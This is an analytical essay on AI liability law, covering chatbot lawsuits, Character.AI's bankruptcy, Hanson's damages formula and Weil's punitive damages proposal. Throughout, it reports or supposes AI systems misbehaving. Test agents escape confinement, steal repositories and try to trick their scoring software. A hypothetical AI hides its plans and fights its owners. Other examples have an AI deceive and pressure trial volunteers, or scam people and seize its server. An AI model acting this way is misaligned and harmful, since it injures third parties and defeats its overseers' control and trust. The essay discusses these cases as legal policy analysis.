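American courts have gone further with chatbots than with agents. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, according to Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether an app is a product. Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods. The American Law Institute's guidance excludes services, though its notes mention many commentators who think software should count as a product.

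In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, rather than the ideas or expression in it. Under this distinction, failing to check users' ages could be a defect, but a character's opinions could not. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the ruling as part of a marked shift in judicial thinking.

The ruling only allowed the case to continue. The court did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death, and other courts may rule differently. At trial, Garcia would have had to prove that a defect in the app led to her son's death. UIC Law Library notes that even a model's creators often cannot explain its decisions, which makes causation harder to prove.

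Other families sued in 2025, in California over ChatGPT and a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and in Colorado and New York over Character.AI. In Texas, a court paused a minor's claims because of an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator. The judge let the claims resume after the arbitrator found that the clause did not cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). A stranger harmed by an AI agent would not usually face this obstacle because they would never have agreed to the developer's terms.

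In January 2026 Character.AI and Google disclosed settlements in five cases from four states. The terms are confidential. Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed Garcia's case and that the parties to the Texas suit expected the settlement to resolve similar suits.

The best-known lawsuit over harm from a chatbot therefore ended without a verdict or an appeal. Rubin's theory of the common law would predict this outcome, because a company that expects many similar lawsuits has good reason to settle a case that might set a bad precedent. The payments may have made Character.AI more careful, but other developers do not know the amounts, so they learn little about what such harm would cost them.

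### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed on October 12, 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its debts and any sale of its business. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that the news site 404 Media took from the chief executive's court declaration. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

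A bankruptcy filing normally stops lawsuits against the company, at least temporarily. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that when the AI voice company Lovo filed in 2026, a federal judge paused a suit by voice actors who accused it of using their voices without proper permission. People with claims against Lovo now have to seek payment through the bankruptcy, alongside its other creditors.

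People the app has already harmed may also be unable to sue its next owner. The company wants to sell its assets free and clear of claims, as far as the law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, the app could continue under a new owner, while those people could claim only against what was left of the old company, mainly the proceeds of the sale.

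Those proceeds are modest. The company announced that a buyer had bid just over $32 million for the platform and that Disney would pay $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's technology (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). The company owes more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). The court is due to decide at a hearing on December 7 and 8 whether the sales go ahead (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, 2026).

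If an AI developer goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. For example, if $20 million remained and ordinary claims totaled $100 million, a family with a valid $5 million claim would get $1 million.

Families who received their settlement money well before the filing are probably in the best position. Some others may still collect from an insurer or from Google, which can easily afford to pay. Without a second defendant like Google, a family that wins in court might collect very little.

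State officials have had trouble too. In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data. The standard contract the company offered buyers included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The states would have to get them some other way, such as through the court's order approving the sale. A licensing agency could have imposed such conditions on the new owner directly.

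Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, but the winning bids in 2026 totaled just over $52 million. In Shavell's model of the judgment-proof problem, a firm has a fixed amount to lose, but an AI company may lose most of its value between the injury and the judgment. Managers who expect this have less reason to worry about lawsuits that will take years.

### Harm to many strangers

In the chatbot cases, families knew which app the users had used, and tort law plainly covers deaths and injuries. Hugging Face had no part in the test that harmed it, but its losses were limited, and OpenAI can presumably afford them. Neither situation is comparable to an agent disrupting a city's power supply and leaving thousands of people injured.

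In some ways, the victims of a power failure would have a stronger case than Hugging Face. Their injuries would be physical, so the economic loss rule would not block their claims. A court would also find it easier to call the activity abnormally dangerous, and product liability might apply if the developer had sold the model. The victims would still have to trace the attack to a particular system and, unless the court adopted strict liability, prove that someone had been careless.

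People who won their cases would still have to collect the money. Ten thousand people with claims averaging $1 million would be owed $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay but many AI developers could not. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law cannot deal adequately with much larger harms. In his reply for LawAI, Weil agrees that existing tort law does too little to deter such harms, but he thinks it can be changed to deter them adequately.

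## How does Robin Hanson's liability formula work?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed an early version of the kind of change Weil wants. In his blog post *Foom Liability* (2023), he suggests that AI developers should pay far more than the harm they cause if an accident looks like the start of a catastrophe.

Foom is a hypothetical, very rapid rise in an AI system's power that escapes its owners' control. In the version Hanson describes, a company gives an AI system the task of improving itself. The system discovers a trick that nobody else knows and that makes it much better at almost everything, and it keeps improving until it is many orders of magnitude more capable. Along the way it becomes an agent, and its values change radically. Its owners either notice nothing worrying or fail to act until the system can hide its plans or resist its owners, and it eventually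 kills everyone.

Hanson thinks foom is very unlikely. His April 2023 Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which argued against a proposed six-month moratorium on AI research, put the chance at "much less than one percent" because foom combines several things that are each rare. Technology seldom advances in one huge jump, few advances improve abilities of every kind, and a single project can seldom keep a powerful technology secret for long. He also doubted that owners who test a profitable system heavily would miss a radical change in its values. According to Shapira in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, Hanson's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was below 1 percent in July 2024.

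Hanson offered liability as a compromise with people who think the danger is much greater than he does. He does not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own, so he looks for rules that would help a lot if foom is likely and do little harm if it isn't. A moratorium would stop useful research in either case. Under his scheme, a developer whose systems never caused this kind of accident would owe no damages, though it might still have to buy insurance.

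Hanson's *This Time Is Always Different* (2026) gives more reasons for opposing a pause. He thinks people learn about AI mainly by using it, so they would learn little during a pause. He also thinks committees with the power to hold back a new technology until it seems safe have typically blocked it indefinitely, and his main example is nuclear energy. He is still "willing to use liability to modestly deter the worse scenarios".

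### Strict liability, extra damages and insurance

Since foom requires so many steps, Hanson expects many near misses for every full catastrophe. An AI system might try to hide its plans and get caught, or escape its owners but lack the skills to do much damage. If developers had to pay for near misses, and pay more for closer ones, their precautions would also make the worst outcome less likely. This approach assumes that small accidents come before large ones.

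Hanson would make developers strictly liable for such accidents. He compares advanced AI to dynamite and pet tigers because, with all three, a court would struggle to say how much care is enough. One commenter replied that courts apply strict liability to activities because they are dangerous, not merely because they are unfamiliar. Otherwise, the builders of the first prestressed concrete building would have been strictly liable too. Porcaro's argument for strict liability avoids this objection because it relies on how dangerous AI agents are, not how new they are.

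Developers would also pay punitive damages, for the usual reason that much harm never leads to a penalty. Anyone at substantial risk of owing such damages would have to carry liability insurance, so that a firm could not ignore losses larger than its own wealth.

### The formula

Hanson calculates the damages as

D = (M + H) × F^N

- **D** is the total the developer owes.
- **H** is the harm the victims suffered.
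- **M** is a fixed amount, greater than zero, that the law adds to the harm.
- **F** is a multiplier greater than 1.
- **N** is how many of eight conditions contributed to causing the harm.

The eight conditions are:

- the AI system was improving itself;
- it was acting as an agent;
- it could do a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner was negligent in monitoring it;
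- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property that did not belong to its owners.

Suppose an AI system does $9 million in harm (H), and the law sets M at $1 million and F at 3. M and H add up to $10 million, and each condition met triples that amount. With four conditions, the developer owes 81 times $10 million, or $810 million. With all eight, it owes 6,561 times $10 million, or about $65.6 billion.

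The result depends heavily on F, as the same accident shows with other multipliers.

| Conditions met | F = 1.5 | F = 2 | F = 3 | F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $15 million | $20 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| 4 | $51 million | $160 million | $810 million | $2.6 billion |
| 8 | $256 million | $2.6 billion | $65.6 billion | $655 billion |

If legislators raised F by 10 percent, from 3 to 3.3, damages for an accident involving all eight conditions would more than double. Doubling M from $1 million to $2 million would add only 10 percent to those damages.

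M matters more when the harm is small. An AI system that tries to escape and gets caught may do only $1,000 in damage, even though the attempt is a serious warning. If four conditions were met and the formula had no M, the developer would owe $81,000, which a large company would hardly notice. With M set at $1 million, it would owe about $81 million.

If F is 3, damages for an accident that meets four conditions are multiplied by 81. On the usual theory of punitive damages, that multiplier would be right if developers paid for only one in 81 such harms. Hanson does not derive F from the probability that developers will pay, and no data exist for doing so.

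Hanson's original post did not say who should receive the money. If it all went to the victims, someone who had lost $9 million could collect $810 million, and people might welcome an AI accident. In June 2024 he added that the victims should get not much more than D, and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". D is the entire award, so he presumably meant H. Taxpayers in general are one possible recipient.

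### Applying it to the Hugging Face breach

Suppose the formula had been law in July 2026, with M at $1 million and F at 3, and the breach had cost Hugging Face $9 million (an invented figure).

Two of the conditions seem fairly clearly met. The models were acting as agents, and they took four private code repositories, which is stealing if copying counts. Two others probably don't apply, since no public evidence suggests that the models were improving themselves or that their values changed greatly during the test. Lawyers could argue about the remaining four.

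*Negligent monitoring.* Staff let the test continue after the June 27 alarm. OpenAI also says in its technical report that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It could answer that it deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. A court would therefore still have to decide whether OpenAI was negligent, even though liability under Hanson's scheme is strict. A finding of negligence would triple any damages but would not determine whether OpenAI owed them.

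*A wide range of tasks.* These were general-purpose models, but OpenAI was testing them only on hacking, so Hugging Face would have to show that the models' other abilities contributed to the break-in.

*Intentional deception.* The agents aimed to trick their test's scoring software. A court might not accept that anyone can deceive software, or that an AI agent has intentions in the legal sense.

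*Fighting for self-control.* Cameron (2026) writes in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that the agent "freed itself from confinement", which sounds like a struggle with its owner. OpenAI calls the models' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. On that account, the models broke through OpenAI's controls because the controls were blocking their attempts to solve the test, and they were not seeking independence.

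OpenAI would owe $90 million if the court accepted only the two clear conditions, and $7.3 billion if it also accepted the four arguable ones. The last condition accepted would add almost $4.9 billion, so both sides would have good reason to spend heavily on expert witnesses.

### Peter McCluskey's version

Some people who are more worried about AI than Hanson liked the idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of AI research, said, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

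The blogger Peter McCluskey at first thought Hanson's proposal was a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most things. By the time of his post *Foom Liability* (2023), he thought it would be a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. He wants the most ambitious AI companies worldwide to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion in damages.

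McCluskey argues that whoever has to pay for an accident will study the risks more carefully than politicians, officials or an industry standards committee. He also sees less danger that established companies would use liability to keep out competitors. He guesses that liability would provide only a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company could pay for the worst accidents.

That shortfall doesn't bother him much. He doesn't think a company like DeepMind would knowingly train a system with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, whatever the law said. He worries more about a less responsible company that is overconfident about safety. Its managers might dismiss the idea of extinction but still respond to an insurer who thought their system had a 5 percent chance of starting a minor war.

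McCluskey went on to guess what would happen if countries agreed to require strict liability for accidents of this kind.

| Outcome | Chance | What he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large companies postpone risky training, but clever startups find ways around the insurance requirement |
| Little effect | 20% | The benefits of AI are so large that companies carry on regardless |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford the insurance, and insurers learn little about safety |
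| Useful delay | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and companies do more safety research |
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers won't write the policies, and expected damages keep rising |

In the leaky ban, safety researchers gain one to five years, but developers who are more reckless may build the most powerful systems. McCluskey is unsure whether that would make people safer. He hopes for the useful delay, in which insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy, and within about eighteen months several companies have bought one for $3 billion.

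Hanson sees the main difficulty as writing a rule that separates software that might foom from software that won't. He compares it to the laws on taxis and hotels, which Uber and Airbnb got around by not fitting the definitions. Some countries might also let weak insurers sell policies that would never pay out. He gives the insurance requirement a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, which he considers a lot given the danger.

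### Can a court apply it?

One commenter objected that liability is for harms, not risks, so if an AI system nearly causes a disaster but hurts nobody, there is no victim who could sue. In reply to a similar question, Hanson said the formula applies whenever someone hurts another person they had a duty not to hurt, an AI system is involved, and at least one of the eight conditions is present. So a near miss, in his sense, must still harm someone.

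This also answers a reader who thought a positive M would make everyone owe money before they had done anything. But it leaves out some of the most alarming near misses. McCluskey imagines an AI system that gains apparent control of several nuclear arsenals and is shut down before any innocent person is clearly harmed. He would set the penalty at about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Under Hanson's formula, the developer would owe nothing unless somebody could prove a loss. If one person proved even a small loss and all eight conditions applied, the developer would owe at least $6.6 billion with the values used above.

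Another reader worried that a company that caught its own AI system trying to escape would keep quiet. One reply was that companies cannot predict which near misses outsiders will detect, so the prospect of heavy damages gives them a reason to prevent all of them. That may be true before an accident, but afterward a company that could owe billions of dollars in damages has a much stronger reason to keep quiet than it has today. Commenters suggested rewarding people who expose such incidents, including the company's own employees.

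Lawyers would also argue over what counts as one accident. Say an AI system does $9 million in harm to each of two companies, and each case involves two conditions that the other does not. If the companies sue separately, the developer owes each of them $90 million, or $180 million in all. If a court treats both harms as one accident with four conditions, the developer owes $1.5 billion. The commenter who raised this problem thought sophisticated AI agents might learn to divide the forbidden behavior among themselves.

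Other readers suggested that a developer that had passed an outside safety audit might pay half as much, or that the law could let companies insure only 80 percent of the damages. Under the second proposal, a developer facing an $810 million judgment would have to pay $162 million itself, which would reduce the moral hazard that full insurance creates.

Hanson does not say who should choose M and F. He hopes that people who accept the general scheme could "just argue over" the values. One supporter suggested that anyone who thinks foom is unlikely could set F close to 1 and M to a small number. But that would make F depend on how likely people think foom is, and Hanson wanted a policy that did not depend on such estimates. He could reply that legislators might agree on a moderate F without agreeing on the risk. His 2026 remark about deterring the worse scenarios "modestly" suggests that he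 would prefer a fairly low F.

Hanson also does not say who would have to prove the conditions. In an ordinary lawsuit, the victim would have to prove them and would need the developer's internal records to show, for example, that a system's values had changed.

Hanson told Weil that the formula was meant to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil said on the AXRP podcast that he doubts it would limit them much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. A jury would have to decide what to do about a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also sees no good reason to give every condition the same weight. The formula raises damages just as much when a system can do a wide range of tasks, which every frontier model can, as when it fights its owners for control.

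Weil thinks judges probably would not adopt a fixed formula on their own, although an expert witness could present one to a jury. A legislature could also write one into a statute and require juries to follow it. Weil would welcome a formula that was easy to apply and tracked the real danger, but he does not think anyone knows how to write one yet. He would rather have juries estimate directly how much harm the developer risked, even if their estimates are rough.

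## How could punitive damages cover harms too large to compensate?

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters so large that nobody could collect compensation. An award that nobody can collect does not deter developers. He would therefore use punitive damages to charge developers for the risk of such a disaster earlier, when one of their systems causes a smaller accident that could have gone much worse.

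On AXRP, Weil describes a company with a 50 percent chance of making $100 billion from a system and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world with it. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of those deaths has an expected cost of $80 billion. Releasing the system is therefore a bad bet for the world, even before counting future generations, but still a good bet for the company because it cannot lose more than it has.

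Weil's main example of an accident that should bring extra damages involves a clinical trial. A company has an AI system run a trial for a risky new drug, and few people volunteer. Instead of reporting this to its supervisors, the system deceives and pressures people into taking part, and perhaps a few hundred of them become ill and sue. The harm is limited, but Weil doubts that the developer could have been confident beforehand that the chance of a catastrophic failure was below one in a million. The developer would owe less if it could show good reasons to think that the system had only narrow, short-term goals.

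He also imagines a system that scams people online to build up resources and takes over the server it runs on before anyone shuts it down. Its victims could sue for what they lost. The jury would then add damages for what the system might have done next.

### The calculation

Weil's formula for the punitive damages in one plaintiff's case is

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- **S** is the punitive damages.
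- **N** is the expected harm from the system that no court could make the developer pay for.
- **CP** is the plaintiff's own loss, which the developer also pays as compensatory damages.
- **CT** is the total compensable harm to expect from the system.
- **EP** measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uncompensable risk.
- **EA** is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

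To estimate N, Weil suggests testing a model for each way it might cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and the chance that a capable model would do it. Suppose a new model has one chance in 10 of being able to shut down a country's power grid, and one chance in 1,000 of doing so if it can. A shutdown would cause $5 trillion in harm that nobody could pay for, so the expected harm is $500 million. A real estimate would add up many such possibilities and would still be a minimum, because evaluators would miss some.

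Suppose the model also has a 5 percent chance of causing a related accident that the developer can pay for, such as a break-in at an electricity company that does $100 million in harm. If this is the only such accident, EP and EA are equal and cancel out. CP is $100 million and CT is 5 percent of that, or $5 million, so the punitive damages are 20 times $500 million, or $10 billion. A 5 percent chance of paying $10 billion costs the developer $500 million on average, which matches the risk it imposes on everyone else.

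This works only if CT is the harm expected before the release. Weil has also suggested that juries could add up the compensable harm the system actually did. CP and CT would then both be $100 million in this example, and the punitive damages would fall to $500 million. The developer would expect to pay only $25 million, since there is a 95 percent chance of no accident and no lawsuit.

EP and EA matter when a system can cause several kinds of accident. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the uncompensable risk, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. Suppose the same model might also give a hospital bad dosing advice. Better controls on the model's access to other computers would help prevent the break-in and the grid shutdown, but better medical training data would do little to prevent the shutdown.

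| | Break-in at the electricity company | Bad dosing advice at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 5% | 50% |
| Harm to the victims | $100 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm | $5 million | $5 million |
| EP | 1 | 0.25 |
| Punitive damages if EP is ignored | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Punitive damages under the formula | $8 billion | $200 million |
| Expected punitive payment | $400 million | $100 million |

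The expected payments still total $500 million, but the developer now has the most to gain from preventing the accident that resembles the catastrophe.

### When the punitive damages are themselves too large

The $10 billion award helps only if someone can pay it. In the extinction example, the developer should expect to pay $80 billion. If its system had a 5 percent chance of causing a near miss, the award would have to be $1.6 trillion. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would expect to pay $500 million, less than 1 percent of the $80 billion its risk costs.

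The proposal therefore works best when near misses are likely and the catastrophic risk is modest. Weil says it requires only a high probability that a dangerous system will cause a near miss before it causes a catastrophe, not thousands of near misses. If legislators announced the rule in advance, expecting such cases could be enough to make developers careful, even if none ever arose.

The line between compensable and uncompensable harm depends on how much insurance a developer can buy. Weil told AXRP that policies usually top out at around $10 billion, though his paper used a threshold of $1 trillion. He would start with a low threshold and raise it for developers that bought more insurance. If a developer had a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and only the risk of larger harms would count toward N.

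### Malice and the economists' multiplier

Weil's proposal extends the standard economic theory of punitive damages, in which a firm that pays for only one injury in four should pay four times the harm each time it pays. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They have in mind injurers who escape because victims do not sue or cannot trace the harm, while Weil applies the theory to injurers who would escape because the harm would be too large to collect damages for.

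American courts generally look instead at how badly the defendant behaved, and they require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages. Weil describes recklessness as something like very bad negligence. The OpenAI staff who let the Hugging Face test continue after an alarm might have met that standard, but a developer that followed every known precaution would not, even if its model still had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone.

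*Insuring Emerging Risks* suggests that courts might apply to AI agents the rule that makes employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. That could make a company liable for what its agent did, but a court would still have to decide whether the agent's deception counts as malice. Weil wants punitive damages to be available without any human malice or recklessness.

Other scholars of law and economics support Weil. Calandrillo (2012) sees no justification for limiting punitive damages to morally reprehensible conduct, because a defendant that has escaped liability before needs deterring even if it behaved decently. He also warns that enormous awards for merely offensive behavior can deter too much and raise prices. Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers, not the employees at fault. That objection applies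 less to Weil's proposal, which aims to change what companies do and does not depend on anyone deserving punishment.

Courts have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's theory, and Weil tells AXRP that he does not expect them to adopt his. Many lawyers think punitive damages exist to express society's disapproval. On that view, it seems wrong to punish a company that was not even negligent. A court would also find it hard to drop the malice requirement for AI alone, so it would have to change the law for everyone.

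### The Supreme Court's limits

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits punitive damages. The leading case is *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore had bought a new BMW without knowing that the company had repainted it. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's highest court allowed him $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found this grossly excessive. It held that defendants must have fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and gave three tests: how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and how it compares with the civil or criminal penalties for similar conduct.

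The U.S. Supreme Court declined in *Gore* to set an exact maximum for the ratio of punitive damages to harm. It came closer in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co v Campbell (2003)*. An insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against one of its customers, and a jury awarded $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages. The Court overturned the award and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process.

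A $10 billion punitive award for a break-in that caused $100 million in damage has a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages of 100 to 1. If the ratio were limited to 9 to 1, the jury could add at most $900 million. The developer would then expect to pay $45 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs other people $500 million.

The State Farm decision also weighs against the economists' theory. Utah's highest court had defended the award partly by saying that State Farm would be punished in only one case in 50,000. Polinsky and Shavell would consider that a good reason for a large multiplier, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells.

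US courts have some precedent for counting harm that never happened when they set punitive damages. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the US Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual harm, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost its victim far more if it had succeeded. The lead opinion quoted the example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and by luck breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. In that example, a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars in punitive damages to teach him to be careful. Criminal law similarly punishes attempted murder more heavily than an assault that caused the same injuries.

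In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed $79.5 million in punitive damages that an Oregon jury had awarded to a smoker's widow. The Court ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit, because the defendant has no chance to defend itself against their claims. Jurors may consider harm to others only in judging how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court added that potential harm, too, counts only if it is potential harm to the plaintiff.

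Probably the most serious constitutional problem for Weil's proposal is that nearly all the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people who aren't parties to the lawsuit. If a life is valued at $10 million, one plaintiff's share of a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is $10. A jury could still treat a developer's risk to the public as a sign of reprehensible conduct, as it could if a man endangered strangers with a gun. But the damages would then reflect how badly the developer behaved, whereas Weil wants them to match the size of the risk.

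### What a statute could change

State legislatures can override judge-made law but not the Constitution.

| Obstacle | Could a state statute remove it? |
|---|---|
| Plaintiffs must prove malice or recklessness | Yes |
| State law does not charge defendants for a catastrophe they merely risked | Yes |
| Damages for a death leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim | Yes |
| Companies need fair notice of the penalty | Largely, by announcing the rule in advance |
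| Punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the harm | No |
| Juries may not punish harm to people outside the lawsuit | No |

In almost every state, relatives can sue for what they lost by a death, and the estate can sue for what the victim suffered before dying, but nobody can sue for the loss of the life itself. Under these rules, damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because there would be no surviving relatives and no medical bills. Weil doubts that a court would apply the rules so literally, but he thinks existing law would generally undervalue deaths from AI.

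Plaintiffs also have to show that their injury was foreseeable. If a careless driver cuts someone off and that person has an unrelated crash two miles later, the first driver owes nothing. A developer can foresee that a misaligned system might hurt people, but probably not exactly how. Weil wants courts to ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which judges could do without new legislation.

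Weil thinks a statute might satisfy much of the Supreme Court's concern about notice, and he is not sure the Constitution would then stand in the way. He may be too optimistic, because the ruling in *Philip Morris* also rests on a defendant's right to answer the claims against it. Legislators might do better to set a fixed penalty for taking an uninsurable risk. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a railroad passenger 66 cents, reasoning that a legislature could fit the penalty to the public wrong rather than to the passenger's loss. Nobody knows whether today's justices would apply that reasoning to a $10 billion penalty. If the state kept the money, the constitutional ban on excessive fines would also apply.

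Weil would send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, which would also need legislation. He concedes that tort reform almost always limits liability, but he thinks legislators considering a ban or a pause on AI training may see liability as the milder choice. In October 2026, Weil called for three changes to the law that would make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

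### Preventing the warning but not the disaster

Weil himself worries that developers might learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. Suppose the developer in the power grid example adds a filter that stops most ordinary break-ins. The chance of the $100 million accident falls from 5 percent to 1 percent, but the risk to the grid stays the same. If punitive damages stayed at $10 billion, the filter would save the developer an expected $400 million.

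Weil's formula is designed to remove that reward. When the accident becomes less likely, CT falls, so the damages in each accident rise. With the filter, damages would be $50 billion per accident, and the developer would still expect to pay $500 million. It could lower that expected payment only by reducing the catastrophic risk or by eliminating compensable accidents.

But this protection fails if the developer cannot pay the higher award. The table compares the filter with a genuine improvement that halves the risk to the grid but leaves the chance of a break-in unchanged.

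| | No change | Filter | Safer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected uncompensable harm | $500 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Chance of the break-in | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| Punitive damages in a break-in | $10 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected payment by a firm that can pay in full | $500 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Expected payment by a firm that can pay $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | $250 million |

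The firm with $10 billion would prefer the filter to the safer system. The developer would present the filter as evidence of good safety work, and the jury would also have to work out that it had made accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely.

Weil also replies that juries should give heavy weight to EP, the link between the small harm and the large one. This helps if some kinds of accident are closely linked to the catastrophe and others are not, but not if all are poorly linked, because the formula compares each accident only with the average. If EP were 0.1 for every accident, the average, EA, would also be 0.1, and the developer would owe as much as if every link were perfect.

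In a discussion of the proposal, Weil described a stricter rule that would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large one. Developers would then have less reason to suppress accidents that reveal little about the larger risk, but they would pay for only part of the catastrophic risk. He accepts that other policies would have to address catastrophes that small accidents do not foreshadow.

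### Can a jury estimate the risk?

A jury would have to decide how risky the particular system was, not how likely AI in general is to destroy humanity. It would judge that risk as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system, using the information the developer had or should have had. The accident can help experts decide which dangers to investigate, but under Weil's method it should not raise their estimate of the odds, because the developer did not know about it at the time. Jurors may find it hard to set the accident aside when judging the odds, since hindsight strongly affects even judges.

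Weil expects each side to hire experts and the jury to choose between them, as juries already do when they set damages for pain and suffering. He thinks rough estimates are good enough as long as they are not biased. Developers respond to what they expect to pay, so awards that are too high in some cases can make up for awards that are too low in others.

Estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and errors of that size do not cancel out. Suppose the correct value of N is $500 million, but half of all juries would put it at $50 million and the other half at $5 billion. With a 5 percent chance of an accident, the awards would be $1 billion and $100 billion, an average of about $50 billion, which is five times the correct $10 billion. But if the developer could pay only $10 billion, it would pay an average of $5.5 billion after an accident, which is too little.

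Weil also argues that regulators would need to know even more than juries, because a good safety rule depends on what would reduce the risk as well as on its size. This is a good answer to people who prefer detailed safety rules, but it is less convincing against a simple ban on the riskiest training, which would not require anyone to put a dollar figure on N. In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) disagrees with Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, who thinks it is premature to rely on existing tort law while AI norms are still taking shape.

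A tax on risky AI systems would require the same estimate before any accident had happened. A carbon tax works because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. In his LawAI commentary, Weil argues that a tax on AI risk would be difficult to set because the effect of a lab's actions on that risk is much harder to see than the effect of emissions. A jury could at least study the accident and any internal records the plaintiff's lawyers had obtained.

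Some developers may think the risk is close to zero and ignore the threat of damages. Weil agrees that liability alone would do little to restrain them. He would require them to buy insurance, so they would have to persuade a more cautious insurer that their system was safe.

### Weil's formula and Hanson's

Robin Hanson's formula bases damages on how many of eight warning signs contributed to an accident, so the court doesn't have to estimate catastrophic risk. In the earlier Hugging Face example, with an invented loss of $9 million, it produced damages of between $90 million and $7.3 billion. Suppose such a breach had a 10 percent chance of happening and the feared catastrophe would cause $5 trillion in harm. To reach the same totals with Weil's method, a jury would have to put the chance of that catastrophe at about one in 600,000 for the lower figure and one in 7,000 for the higher. Legislators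 would in effect be choosing such odds when they set the multiplier in Hanson's formula.

The two methods also reward different precautions. If OpenAI made a catastrophe half as likely but its agents still met the same conditions, Hanson's formula would leave damages unchanged, while Weil's would halve them, provided the jury recognized the improvement. Weil's method ties damages more closely to the risk, but it would make a developer's liability much harder to predict.

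A formula written into a statute could fare better in court than a jury's estimate of a remote catastrophe, because *Gore* requires fair notice of how severe a penalty might be and the formula gives more of it. But Hanson's awards would soon exceed the Supreme Court's usual limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. With two conditions met, the $90 million total includes $81 million in punitive damages, exactly nine times Hugging Face's loss. A third condition would raise the ratio to 29 to 1.

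## What liability laws have been proposed, and who backs them?

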